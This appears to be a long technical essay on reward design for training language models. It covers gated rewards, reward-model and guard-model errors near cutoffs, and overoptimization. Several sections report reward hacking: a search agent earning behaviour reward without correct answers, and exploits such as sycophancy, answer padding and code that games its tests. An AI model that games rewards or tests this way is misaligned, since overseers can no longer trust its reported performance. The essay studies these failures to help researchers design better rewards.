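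Their exponential reward gives full credit to a summary that is within the limit and no more than 10% short of it. Outside that range, the reward falls gradually, half as fast for each missing word as for each extra word. With a limit of 100 words, a 95-word summary scores 1, a 30-word summary scores 0.74 and a 120-word summary scores 0.82. A summary that exceeds the limit by 20 words can therefore score higher than a very short one within it. A developer with a strict limit would need a larger penalty for exceeding it.

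On a Llama model, the plateau reward had the highest share of outputs that met their length instruction, at 70.5%, compared with 61.2% for the exponential reward and 34.1% before training. One plausible reason is that rewarding closeness to the limit draws outputs toward it, so small variations in length push more of them over. But on a Gemma model, the exponential reward did better on every measure, so the result may depend on the model.

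The study also scored each output with a penalty of one point for each unit of length outside the permitted range and half a point for each unit by which an otherwise acceptable output was too far from the limit. Every deviation adds to the penalty, so short and long outputs can't cancel each other as they do in an average length. Training the Llama model with the exponential reward reduced the average penalty from 25.0 to 2.3. At most 23% of the outputs can have had a penalty of 10 or more, since a larger share would have pushed the average above 2.3, so most outputs must have been fairly close to the requested lengths. This isn't evidence that an ordinary gate causes hugging, because training directly rewarded closeness to the limit.

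### Paying for behavior only when the answer is correct

Liu and colleagues gave their length bonus only to correct answers, whereas Hammoud and colleagues added a length reward whether or not the answer was right. Even with length weighted twice as heavily as correctness, Hammoud and colleagues' model solved 85.4% of GSM8K problems, slightly more than the 83.6% it solved before training.

Verma describes a case where summing rewards to train a search agent, a language model that looks up information before it answers, went badly. The agent's reward was the sum of a correctness score, which measured word overlap with the right answer, and several terms for behavior. The agent gained reward for basing its answer on the text it found, and lost reward for making many searches, repeating searches or issuing malformed commands.

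After 500 training steps, the agent's answers exactly matched the right ones 26.8% of the time. By step 1,000 this had fallen to 19.9%, although the training score had risen to about 0.50. The agent had learned to earn reward for good search behavior without answering correctly. Training collapsed around step 1,300, with overlong responses. Verma doubled the maximum response length, but training collapsed again about 100 steps later, so the length limit was not the underlying problem.

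The solution was a gate on the behavior terms. If F is the correctness score, from 0 to 1, and A is the total of the behavior terms, the new reward is

F + F · σ(F) · A,

where σ(F) = 1/(1 + exp(−F)). The factor in front of A is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for a score of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. With A at 0.5, a wrong answer used to earn 0.5, as much as a half-correct answer with no credit for behavior. With the gate, the wrong answer earns nothing.

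With this gate, a more correct answer earns more unless the penalties outweigh the behavior bonuses by more than about 1. Unlike an all-or-nothing gate, the smooth gate also gives partly correct answers some credit for good behavior. But because A includes the penalties, a completely wrong answer loses nothing for wasteful searching.

Verma's later comparisons support the gate, but they come from one project, and some of the planned tests were unfinished. An agent trained without the gate did not collapse but performed worse than one trained with it. An agent rewarded only for correctness did collapse, so the behavior terms were useful when included in the right way. The gate also depends on the policy getting some answers at least partly right, because the behavior terms have no effect if nearly every answer scores zero. In that case, Verma recommends first training on worked examples or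 giving more partial credit.

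## Why a gate model is often wrong just past its cutoff

A gate on safety or helpfulness relies on a model trained on human labels, because software can't measure either one exactly, as it can token counts. The model's classifications tend to be least reliable near the cutoff, which is where a threshold-hugging policy's outputs fall.

### Borderline cases divide the people who label them

Annotators agree more about clear cases than about close ones. Touvron and colleagues compared Llama 2 with other chat models by having three people rate each pair of responses on a seven-point scale. They measured the raters' agreement with Gwet's AC2, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for chance-level agreement. It was near 0.55 when one model was clearly better and near 0.37 when the two models won about equally often.

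Splits among judges are also common. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual votes behind two datasets of human comparisons. In MultiPref, four people judged each pair of responses and disagreed about which was better on about 39% of pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people judged each pair and disagreed on 24%. Both figures leave out pairs on which every vote was a tie or a slight preference.

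Carelessness explains only a small part of the disagreement. The researchers read a sample of the disagreements and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Differences in length were a likely cause in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in a response were a likely cause in 14% and 24%. In one MultiPref example, a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejected the idea and the other listed some ways, and people can read both carefully and still disagree about which is better.

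Experience doesn't remove the problem either. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) cites a study by Alipour and colleagues in which experienced content moderators disagreed substantially about the same material. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that annotators sometimes have no settled preference for their labels to reflect.

### What a model learns from divided labels

In theory, a model trained on divided labels should give a probability near one half. Suppose a share p of annotators prefer response A to response B, and the reward model gives A a probability q of being preferred. The average training loss is

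−p · log q − (1 − p) · log(1 − q),

which is lowest when q equals p. Reward models usually express q through the difference between two scores, and the ideal difference is log(p/(1 − p)). That is 2.94 if 95% of annotators prefer A, 0.41 if 60% do, and zero if they split evenly.

Developers train many safety classifiers with the same loss. If half of all annotators would call an output safe, the ideal probability is 0.5. If the cutoff is also 0.5, small details of wording would decide whether the output passes.

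Actual reward models are often more decisive than this. Developers usually combine the votes on each pair into a majority label, so a 3–2 split looks the same in training as a 5–0 vote. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested a published reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, on MultiPref. It gave its preferred response an average probability of 0.84 when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.76 when most called the pair a tie. A smaller model trained on every vote was less decisive, at 0.67 and 0.58. But the researchers found that standard models treated divided pairs much like pairs on which people agreed, even when trained on every vote.

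A case that divides people can therefore score far from the cutoff, so a large margin doesn't guarantee that people would agree with the verdict. Some newer methods try to preserve the information that majority labels discard. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains on the split of votes, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* trains on how strongly people preferred a response. The second method made reward models less confident on subtle pairs and greatly reduced errors with large margins. For Llama 2, Meta also used strength of preference, requiring a larger gap in scores when annotators saw a larger difference between responses. Lambert notes that Meta dropped this requirement for Llama 3 because it helped less as the models grew.

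Confidence scores vary just as much among guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a model that only outputs a label with one that reasons before its verdict. The label-only model's probabilities differed from its actual accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on average. The reasoning model put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, so almost none were borderline and the margin is little help in judging which verdicts to trust. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate guard models it tested, but that their confidence was less reliable than their verdicts.

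### Error as a function of the margin

Any score contains some error, but the error changes the verdict only if it is larger than the distance between the score and the cutoff. An output that scores 0.1 above the cutoff should have failed if the gate model overrated it by more than 0.1. For an output that scores 1.0 above, the error would have to exceed 1.0.

To turn this into a probability, assume that the score equals true quality plus an error, and that the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Assume also that there is no prior information, meaning that every level of true quality is equally likely before the gate model gives its score. An output with margin m then truly fails with probability

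Φ(−m/σ),

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution used earlier. If σ is 0.5, the probability is 42% at a margin of 0.1, 16% at 0.5 and 2% at 1. A more accurate gate model narrows the unreliable zone but doesn't remove it. If σ is 0.1, the 42% moves to a margin of 0.02.

Llama 2's reward models show the expected pattern. Annotators recorded how much better their preferred response was, and the next table shows how often each reward model, on its own test set, ranked the two responses as the annotators did. Guessing would give 50%.

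| Annotator's rating of the preferred response | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |

These comparisons are between two responses, while a gate compares one response with a fixed value, but the arithmetic is the same. Under the formula, the safety model's accuracies correspond to gaps of about 1.6, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 standard deviations of error. Some of the apparent error in the last row must come from the annotators, who said they were unsure.

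*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) isolates the effect of the gap between scores by spacing a set of known scores evenly without changing their order, which makes the smallest gaps as large as possible. Models that learned from the evenly spaced scores ranked responses more accurately, especially when they had little training data. The improvement was greatest on pairs whose scores had been closest together.

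More recent studies sort a judge's verdicts by its confidence. When only two verdicts are possible, a confidence of 0.5 means the judge's score is exactly at a cutoff of 0.5. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. JEV judged 4,850 items, some asking which of two responses was better and others whether the evidence supported an answer. JEV was right on 55.1% of the 214 items where its confidence was below 0.6, and on 97.8% of the 2,332 where its confidence was 1.

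Items on which JEV had low confidence were also hard for GPT-6, a much more expensive judge. GPT-6 was right on 69.6% of the items where JEV's confidence was below 0.6 and on 97.8% of those where it was 1. So one judge's low confidence is partly a sign that the item itself is difficult.

Confidence doesn't always separate right verdicts from wrong ones so well. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested JEV on seven sets of items that people had graded on scales. They calculated the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 0.5 if confidence carried no information. It was between 0.57 and 0.70 on six of the sets and 0.49 on the seventh, which contained essays by language learners.

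In a small comparison in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a language model judged sets of three stories and rated its own confidence from 1 to 5. Its agreement with people rose steeply but unevenly with its confidence. It agreed with them on 92.8% of the 69 sets it rated 5, but only about as often as chance at 2 or 3. At 4, it did no better than chance when the human annotators were confident. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) warns that accuracy may rise with confidence on one sample but not on the next, so developers need to measure the relationship for their own gate model before relying on it.

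### Regression to the mean

The formula with no prior information is too optimistic if outputs that truly pass are rare. Suppose true quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the cutoff is 2, and σ is 0.5. An output that scores exactly 2 could have a quality of 1.5 and be overrated by 0.5, or have a quality of 2.5 and be underrated by 0.5. The two errors are equally likely, but outputs of quality 1.5 are about seven times as common, so the output is much more likely to be overrated.

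Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Among outputs with the same extreme score, the average true quality is closer to the mean than the score is. Here the error has a variance of 0.25 and true quality has a variance of 1, so outputs with score s have an average true quality of s/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8s. True quality varies around that average with a standard deviation of 0.45. Outputs that score 2 have an average true quality of 1.6.

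| Score | Margin | Truly fail, no prior information | Truly fail, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 | 50% | 81% |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 2% | 19% |

With the bell curve, an output needs a margin of 0.5 before it is even as likely as not to be good enough.

These figures are calculated assuming that true quality and the gate model's errors both follow normal distributions, and that the errors average zero and have the same spread at every level of quality. Any of these assumptions may be false for a real gate model, which may, for example, make larger errors on unusual text.

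The direction of the effect depends on where the cutoff lies. Regression to the mean makes a gate look too good when developers set a standard that the reference model seldom meets. If the cutoff were −2 in the same example, outputs near it would be unusually bad for this policy, so their true quality would tend to be higher than their scores. Only 19% of those scoring exactly −2 would truly fall short. The Llama 2 safety cutoff of 0.15 may be similarly low for ordinary prompts, where most answers are presumably safe.

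A score can also account for this effect in advance if it is a calibrated probability, so that, for example, 70% of the outputs that score 0.7 are truly good. Outputs that score exactly at the cutoff c are then bad with probability 1 − c, which is 50% for a cutoff of 0.5 but only 5% for a cutoff of 0.95. A strict cutoff on a calibrated score can therefore make even the outputs that barely pass fairly reliable.

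However, calibration is hard to transfer from one set of outputs to another. Li, Miao and colleagues tried to correct JEV's probabilities with temperature scaling, a one-number adjustment that makes every probability more or less extreme. They chose the number using a small sample from each benchmark and tested it on other items from the same benchmark. This improved the probabilities on one benchmark and worsened them on the other two. Training a policy changes the outputs much more than drawing new items from a benchmark does, so calibration may not hold after training.

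### Why precision falls when outputs crowd the cutoff

Developers often summarize a gate by its precision, here the share of passing outputs that deserve to pass. (Meta's figure of 0.89 for Llama 2 instead measures the share of flagged outputs that were flagged correctly.) A gate's precision is an average over all the margins in the test set, so it will differ for a policy that produces a different mix of margins, even though the gate model hasn't changed.

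A gate model's precision can be much lower on a policy's outputs than on a test set. Suppose σ is 0.5 and we use the formula with no prior information. If the passing outputs in a test set are spread evenly over margins from 0 to 4, about 5% of them truly fail, so precision is 95%. If a policy's outputs are spread evenly over margins from 0 to 0.5, about 32% truly fail, so precision is 68%.

Regression to the mean can widen this gap. Suppose developers build a varied test set in which true quality has a mean of 2, equal to the cutoff, and a standard deviation of 2, so that it contains many excellent outputs and many terrible ones. A gate model with σ = 0.5 has a precision of 92% on this set. The reference model's outputs have a mean quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as before. About 3.7% of them pass the gate, and only 45% of those have a true quality above the cutoff.

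Suppose the policy is trained with a large bonus for passing, a KL penalty and no competing reward. In the ideal policy, passing responses keep the relative frequencies they had in the reference model. Nearly all of the policy's outputs now pass, but only 45% are good enough. That is a large improvement on the reference model's 2.3%, although a developer who relied on the test set would have expected 92%.

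In this example, the gate model's precision is low because most of the policy's passing outputs pass by small margins and come from a population in which truly good outputs are rare. The policy hasn't found a flaw in the gate model. It doesn't favor overrated outputs, and the gate model's errors are as random as they were on the test set.

A trade-off between true quality and helpfulness makes the problem worse, because an overrated answer can pass while giving up less helpfulness. If each unit of true quality reduces helpfulness by 2β, where β is the strength of the KL penalty, the share of outputs scoring exactly 2 that truly fail rises from 81% to 96% under the ideal policy. A real policy can approach this only if overrated answers have something in common that training can reinforce, since random errors scattered over unrelated texts would be hard to learn.

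The judge JEV was about 89% accurate over all 4,850 items but 55% accurate where its confidence was below 0.6. If a policy crowded most of its outputs into that low-confidence band, and accuracy there stayed the same, JEV's overall accuracy would fall toward 55%. This is only a rough projection, because Li, Miao and colleagues didn't train a policy against JEV.

Studies that test judges on new outputs find lower accuracy, although they don't isolate the effect of small margins. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small judge to predict whether an answer to a science question met each criterion in a list. They measured macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance on met and unmet criteria and has a maximum of 1. The judge scored 0.835 on a test set with two answers to each question, one from the dataset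 and one from a model. When the researchers added answers from two other models, its score fell to 0.741. The larger set still included the original answers, so the judge presumably scored below 0.741 on the new ones.

Xie and colleagues also used judges of four sizes as rewards and found that test accuracy didn't predict which would train the best policy. The largest judge was the most accurate on the fixed test set, at 0.864, but the policy trained with it ranked last of the four. In a sample taken late in training, this judge gave nearly identical scores, close to the maximum, to every answer within each group, so training had almost no difference to reinforce.

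Touvron and colleagues at Meta observed that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the policy starts producing new kinds of responses, so they collected new human comparisons every week, using the latest versions of the policy. For a gate, the most relevant sample would be the trained policy's own outputs just past the cutoff. If people judged a few hundred of those, developers would have a direct estimate of the gate's precision where the policy operates.

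### Unclear standards and mistaken models

When a gate model and a person disagree about a borderline output, the model may have made a mistake, or the standard may not settle the case. Accuracy figures usually count both as errors. A better model or more training data can reduce only the first kind, because in the second the standard doesn't define a correct answer.

Someone can tell them apart by studying the disputed items without knowing what the judges decided. Li, Miao and colleagues did this for several benchmarks, including JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognize correct answers to hard questions. JEV and GPT-6 disagreed on 69 of its items, and the human adjudicator sided with GPT-6 on 57, JEV on one, and neither on 11. Most of these items had a clear answer that JEV got wrong.

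HaluEval, a benchmark of factual answers, gave the opposite result. Both judges seemed to be wrong on 26 of the items that the adjudicator examined, but the evidence didn't support the benchmark's label on 24 of them. Faulty labels are also a problem in the training data of gate models. After the adjudicator's corrections, JEV's accuracy on the 240 answers in this check was 95.8%.

Rao and Callison-Burch looked at 72 of JEV's most confident errors on items that several people had graded. The graders had disagreed with one another on 62 of these items, so only 10 of the errors contradicted a unanimous human verdict. How much this disagreement explains depends on how often graders split on the other items.

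The boundary between two levels can be arbitrary, as it was for the learner essays, on which JEV's confidence carried no information. The label for each criterion was the average of the human ratings, rounded to the nearest level, and 46.8% of the averages fell exactly halfway between two levels. Another judge, Perplexity's Decider, rated the essays 0.46 levels too low on average when halves were rounded up, but its average error was almost zero when they were rounded down. If a gate's cutoff fell at such a boundary, the rounding rule would determine whether many of the essays passed.

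Some criteria are harder to apply than others. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4o's verdicts as reference labels and had a person check 600 of them. The person agreed with 90.9%, weighted by importance. Most disagreements involved qualities such as completeness, specificity and clarity, and few involved facts or explicit instructions. A gate on clarity will probably have a wider band of disputed cases than a gate that checks for a required warning.

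In *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern among ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. A language model rated responses from about 70,000 pairs on each rule. The rules on which its ratings varied most were the worst at predicting which response people preferred. The correlation between variation and accuracy was −0.84 in one dataset and −0.96 in another. This may be because the model's ratings on those rules were close to random guesses.

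This is only indirect evidence about ambiguity. One model's ratings varied across different responses, which doesn't show whether people would disagree about any particular response. A rule could also predict overall preference poorly because people cared more about something else. Still, the finding suggests that gates on some rules are much less reliable than gates on others.

Developers can check their gate by giving several careful judges the written standard and a sample of outputs from just past the cutoff. If the judges agree with one another but not with the gate model, the problem is the model. A stronger judge can then help. GPT-6 correctly judged 63 of the 96 items that JEV got wrong with a confidence below 0.6.

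If the judges disagree, developers have to decide what the standard requires. They might fail any output that even one judge considers unsafe, which is a stricter rule. If they leave the standard unclear, a policy that hugs the cutoff will tend to produce answers that people disagree about, and improving the gate model won't change that.

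## Gate errors far from the cutoff, and the effect of a yes-or-no reward

If a gate model's errors are about the same size at every score, its decisions are least reliable near the cutoff. That assumption is reasonable for outputs like those in its training data. But optimization also produces unfamiliar outputs, and a reward model can score these far past the cutoff even when they are bad.

### When higher scores go with worse outputs

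Reward-model overoptimization occurs when training keeps raising the reward model's score while true quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it with a gold model in place of human judges, as Dai, Chen and colleagues later did. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels, then optimized against them with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

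Both methods kept raising the smaller model's score, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. With best-of-n sampling, the gain in the gold score closely followed

d · (a − b · d),

where a sets the early gain and b the later decline. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the formula was d · (a − b · log d), which returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Larger reward models and more training data both reduced the decline.

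Ordinary random error can't explain a fall in true quality. In the earlier example of regression to the mean, high scores exaggerated quality, but a higher score still meant higher quality on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in that data, the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and the policy then writes answers far longer than anyone wants.

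Overoptimization still affects recent models. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained policies for clinical counseling and creative writing. When they used only a reward model, its scores kept rising, but results on external benchmarks eventually declined. Penalizing the unwanted behaviors that emerged improved the results, and the penalties still helped after the researchers retrained the reward model on those behaviors.

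More preference data delays the decline, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in true reward that is roughly proportional to

√min(K, log M),

where K is the KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data. K should therefore grow only with the logarithm of M. Ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more units of divergence, which in best-of-n sampling means choosing from about ten times as many candidates. They tested the data part of the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward models, the formula explained 99% of the variation in the peak gold score, while a straight line in M explained 57%. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, so it remains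 to be seen how well the formula fits policies that change during training.

### The outputs with the highest scores

A score can be informative about ordinary outputs and still be wrong about the best-scoring one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example:

| Output | Probability at the start | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
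| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

A and B together make up 98% of outputs, and the score correctly ranks A above B, but it ranks C highest. Under the formula for the ideal policy, C's share grows from 2% to 23% with a KL penalty of β = 0.01, and to 69% with β = 0.005. A gate at 0.6 with a large bonus would give A and C the same reward, so they would keep their original odds and C would make up only 4% of outputs.

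*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a study of best-of-n sampling, describes a reward model that scored a wrong answer to a math problem higher than 99.8% of all the responses in the experiment. The answer was long and laid out in steps, but it didn't follow the required format. Almost any cutoff would have let the answer through by a wide margin. This single example doesn't show how common such errors are.

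Errors at the top of the scale matter most because optimization gives the highest-scoring responses the most weight. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate that a reward model can misgrade most responses and still train a nearly optimal policy, provided it ranks the best ones correctly. They also measured the accuracy of their rubric-based rewards at both ends of the scale. A rubric is a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. The rubrics agreed with a stronger judge on 66.2% of pairs of responses from a weak model, but on only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger model.

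Those figures count ties as wrong, so 40.3% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. Two good responses often tie because they meet the same criteria, and a tie does less damage than a reversed ranking. Still, Zhang and colleagues found that distinguishing between good responses mattered. When they refined the rubrics by comparing varied, excellent responses, accuracy on the stronger model's pairs rose to 47.9%. In long training runs on health and finance questions, policies trained with the original rubrics peaked early and then quickly got worse, while those trained with the refined rubrics kept their gains for much longer.

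### Exploits that score as well as good answers

A reward model reduces a response to one number, so very different responses can get the same score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for such cases. They trained a language model to find responses that a fixed reward model overrates. They trained a classifier, the Auditor, alongside it to recognize these exploits from the reward model's internal activations. The exploits included agreeing with users who are wrong, padding answers, and writing code to game the tests.

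They then compared 500 genuine responses with 500 exploits, all of which scored above 0.85. The table shows the average for each group.

| Measure | Genuine responses | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor's confidence that the response is genuine | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The reward scores are close partly because the researchers selected both groups for high scores. Because of this selection, the comparison can't establish how often a high-scoring response is an exploit. It shows that high-scoring exploits exist and that other measures can distinguish them when the reward score can't. Raising the cutoff from, say, 0.85 to 0.9 would do little to remove these exploits.

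Beigi and colleagues used the Auditor to reduce the reward for suspected exploits. Genuine responses kept about 80% of their reward, and exploits kept 5% to 7%. For one model, 18.4% of programs gamed their tests with this method, compared with 56.9% with ordinary training. The method is a smooth gate on a second measurement, and it helped because that measurement contained information the first lacked.

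### Harm that a safety judge confidently passes

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, studied the commercial judge JEV's errors far from the cutoff. They treated a verdict as confident if its probability was at least 0.93, so a confident miss is a harmful response that JEV passes, giving it at most a 7% probability of harm.

In a test before any training, on responses that people had labeled, JEV confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful ones, or 11%, and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Systems that save money by sending only uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge would never recheck these 30 responses.

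Using a different guard model wouldn't solve the problem. When each judge marked the same share of its verdicts as uncertain, Llama-Guard-3 had 29 confident misses and WildGuard had 33, compared with JEV's 30. Llama-Guard-3 also missed 15 of JEV's 30, whereas independent errors would have overlapped on about three. Raising the probability required for a confident verdict to 0.99 reduced JEV's confident misses to 1.9% of harmful responses but left 63% of all responses needing a second judge.

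### The same judge as a graded and a yes-or-no reward

Lee and colleagues then trained language models on harmful prompts, with JEV's verdicts as the reward. The graded reward was one minus the probability of harm. The yes-or-no reward was a gate, equal to 1 if that probability was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so lowering the probability further did not increase the reward.

A separate judge, Qwen3Guard, labeled harmful responses for measurement only, and its labels did not affect the reward. The main measure was the share of all responses to harmful prompts that Qwen3Guard labeled harmful and JEV passed with high confidence. The researchers compared this share in the first 50 training steps with the share in steps 150 to 299.

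This share fell in all 11 runs with the graded reward, significantly in seven of them. It rose significantly in both runs with the yes-or-no reward, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. The next table compares runs that used the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and training settings.

| Measure | Graded, run 1 | Graded, run 2 | Yes-or-no, run 1 | Yes-or-no, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently passed harm, early | 1.48% | 1.74% | 2.41% | 2.00% |
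| Confidently passed harm, late | 0.54% | 1.30% | 3.93% | 3.74% |
| All harmful responses, early | 10.3% | 13.9% | 17.1% | 19.5% |
| All harmful responses, late | 3.0% | 4.0% | 16.5% | 12.4% |
| Groups with no training signal | 75% | 70% | 92% | 92% |

In the graded runs, total harm fell faster than confidently passed harm, so confidently passed harm made up a growing share of what remained. In the second run, that share rose from 13% to 32%. Someone who tracked only the share might conclude that the policy was learning to exploit JEV, even though the amount of confidently passed harm was falling.

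The yes-or-no runs would have looked successful on an ordinary safety test. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the original model gave harmful answers 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% and 16.7% after the two yes-or-no runs. The graded runs ended at 4.0% and 15.3%.

The yes-or-no reward often provides no training signal. The algorithm samples a group of eight responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If all eight earn the same reward, the group has no effect. This happened in 92% of harmful-prompt groups under the yes-or-no reward, compared with 70% to 75% under the graded one. A policy that passes 99% of the time, independently on each attempt, would get eight passes in about 92% of its groups.

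The graded reward also distinguishes between responses on the same side of the cutoff. A response with a 30% probability of harm earns 0.70 and one with a 2% probability earns 0.98, but both earn 1 under the yes-or-no rule. Because the algorithm scales rewards by their spread within each group, even small differences can affect training. This may explain why harmful responses that JEV confidently passed also became less common. If JEV rates them even slightly riskier than harmless responses, the graded reward favors the harmless ones.

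### Limits of the comparison

The evidence against the yes-or-no reward comes from two runs on one model. Lee and colleagues also trained policies on yes-or-no verdicts from GPT-4o-mini. Harmful output that was confidently passed increased in both Llama runs and decreased in both runs on a Qwen model, but none of these changes was significant.

In an after-the-fact breakdown by subject, the rise under JEV's yes-or-no reward was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts (5.2 and 6.7 points). On the others it was 1.1 and 1.2 points. Health prompts were about a tenth of the harmful prompts, so they account for only a little over a third of the total rise. The result on health prompts also depends on using Qwen3Guard as the reference judge, because the change there was not significant under a second reference judge, gpt-oss.

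It's also unclear how much of the measured harm people would consider harmful. Two annotators labeled 200 responses from late in two of the graded runs. Their Cohen's kappa was only 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Of the 60 responses that JEV confidently passed and Qwen3Guard flagged, 13.3% were harmful according to the final human label. The two annotators never both labeled a confident miss harmful. So people may find many of these responses borderline, even though JEV scored them far from its cutoff. The annotators didn't label any responses from the yes-or-no runs, so the rise there has no human check.

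A graded reward isn't always safe either. When WildGuard's probability replaced JEV's, confidently passed harm barely changed by Qwen3Guard's labels, but it rose in both runs by gpt-oss's labels. The rise was significant in one run, from 0.95% to 2.01% of responses to harmful prompts.

None of this tests for threshold hugging. A policy that hugged the yes-or-no cutoff would produce many responses with a probability of harm just below 0.5, but the main measure counts only those at or below 0.07. Comparing the distributions of JEV's probabilities under the two rewards would show whether responses also clustered near 0.5.

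### With and without a cap

A stopping gate caps the reward, which removes the incentive to seek extreme scores. The model in *Chasing the Tail* can illustrate the benefits and drawbacks of a cap. Suppose a gate accepts every response that scores above the starting model's median and rewards them all equally. The table shows what share of the starting model's responses the policy's average output would beat, if nothing competes with the score.

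| Reward model's ranking | No cap, very strong optimization | Gate at the median |
|---|---|---|
| Correct throughout | 100% | 75% |
| Reversed within the better half | 50% | 75% |
| Reversed within the worse half | 100% | 75% |

With no cap, the policy settles on the highest-scoring response. This is the best response if the ranking is correct, but only an average one if the better half is in reverse order. The gate gives the same result in all three cases because only errors that move a response across the cutoff affect it. Those errors are most common among borderline outputs. If a higher score also reduces some other reward, the policy's outputs gather just above the median, so its average output falls toward the 50th percentile and small scoring errors matter more.

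Experiments confirm that a cap can help, but its shape and position matter. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model on a reward model's raw score. Another language model then preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's only 0.1% of the time, adjusted for length. A fixed ceiling on the reward reduced the damage, but they preferred a gradual cap, which compares a response's score with that of a reference response. The reward is 0.5 if the scores are equal, 0.88 if the response scores two units higher, and 0.98 if it scores four units higher. The resulting policy won 70.8% of comparisons.

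Two other designs failed. One limited scores to a band around their running average, and the resulting policy won no comparisons, presumably because the band moved up with the scores. The other resembled a sharp gate three units above the reference. It gave little reward for early progress, and reward hacking appeared later in training. A cutoff that high may have been in the range where the reward model was unreliable.

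There is also a theoretical argument for sharp gates. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that when rewards must lie between 0 and a fixed maximum, a policy trained under a KL penalty is most useful if it gets the maximum above a threshold and nothing below it. In one example, the starting model gives the better of two responses 10% of the time. Using the user's true values of 2 and 1 as rewards raises this to 23%, while rewards of 3 and 0 raise it to 69%.

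Their proof doesn't conflict with the results for JEV. It assumes that the score measures what the user wants, that the policy reaches its ideal distribution, and that each prompt has its own threshold, equal to the average value the finished policy achieves on that prompt. A fixed cutoff of 0.5 on an imperfect judge meets none of these conditions. The proof also doesn't cover how many groups provide no signal during training.

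Capping the reward changes the main danger from an unfamiliar output with a very high score to a large number of borderline outputs, though the gate can still confidently pass bad ones. Moskovitz and colleagues tried to avoid both dangers with their proxy points, but these applied to average scores. For a gate, developers could have people judge the trained policy's outputs in several score bands, from just past the cutoff to the top. If errors keep getting rarer as scores rise, the policy could safely earn more reward for higher scores. If errors become common again near the top, the reward should level off before that point.
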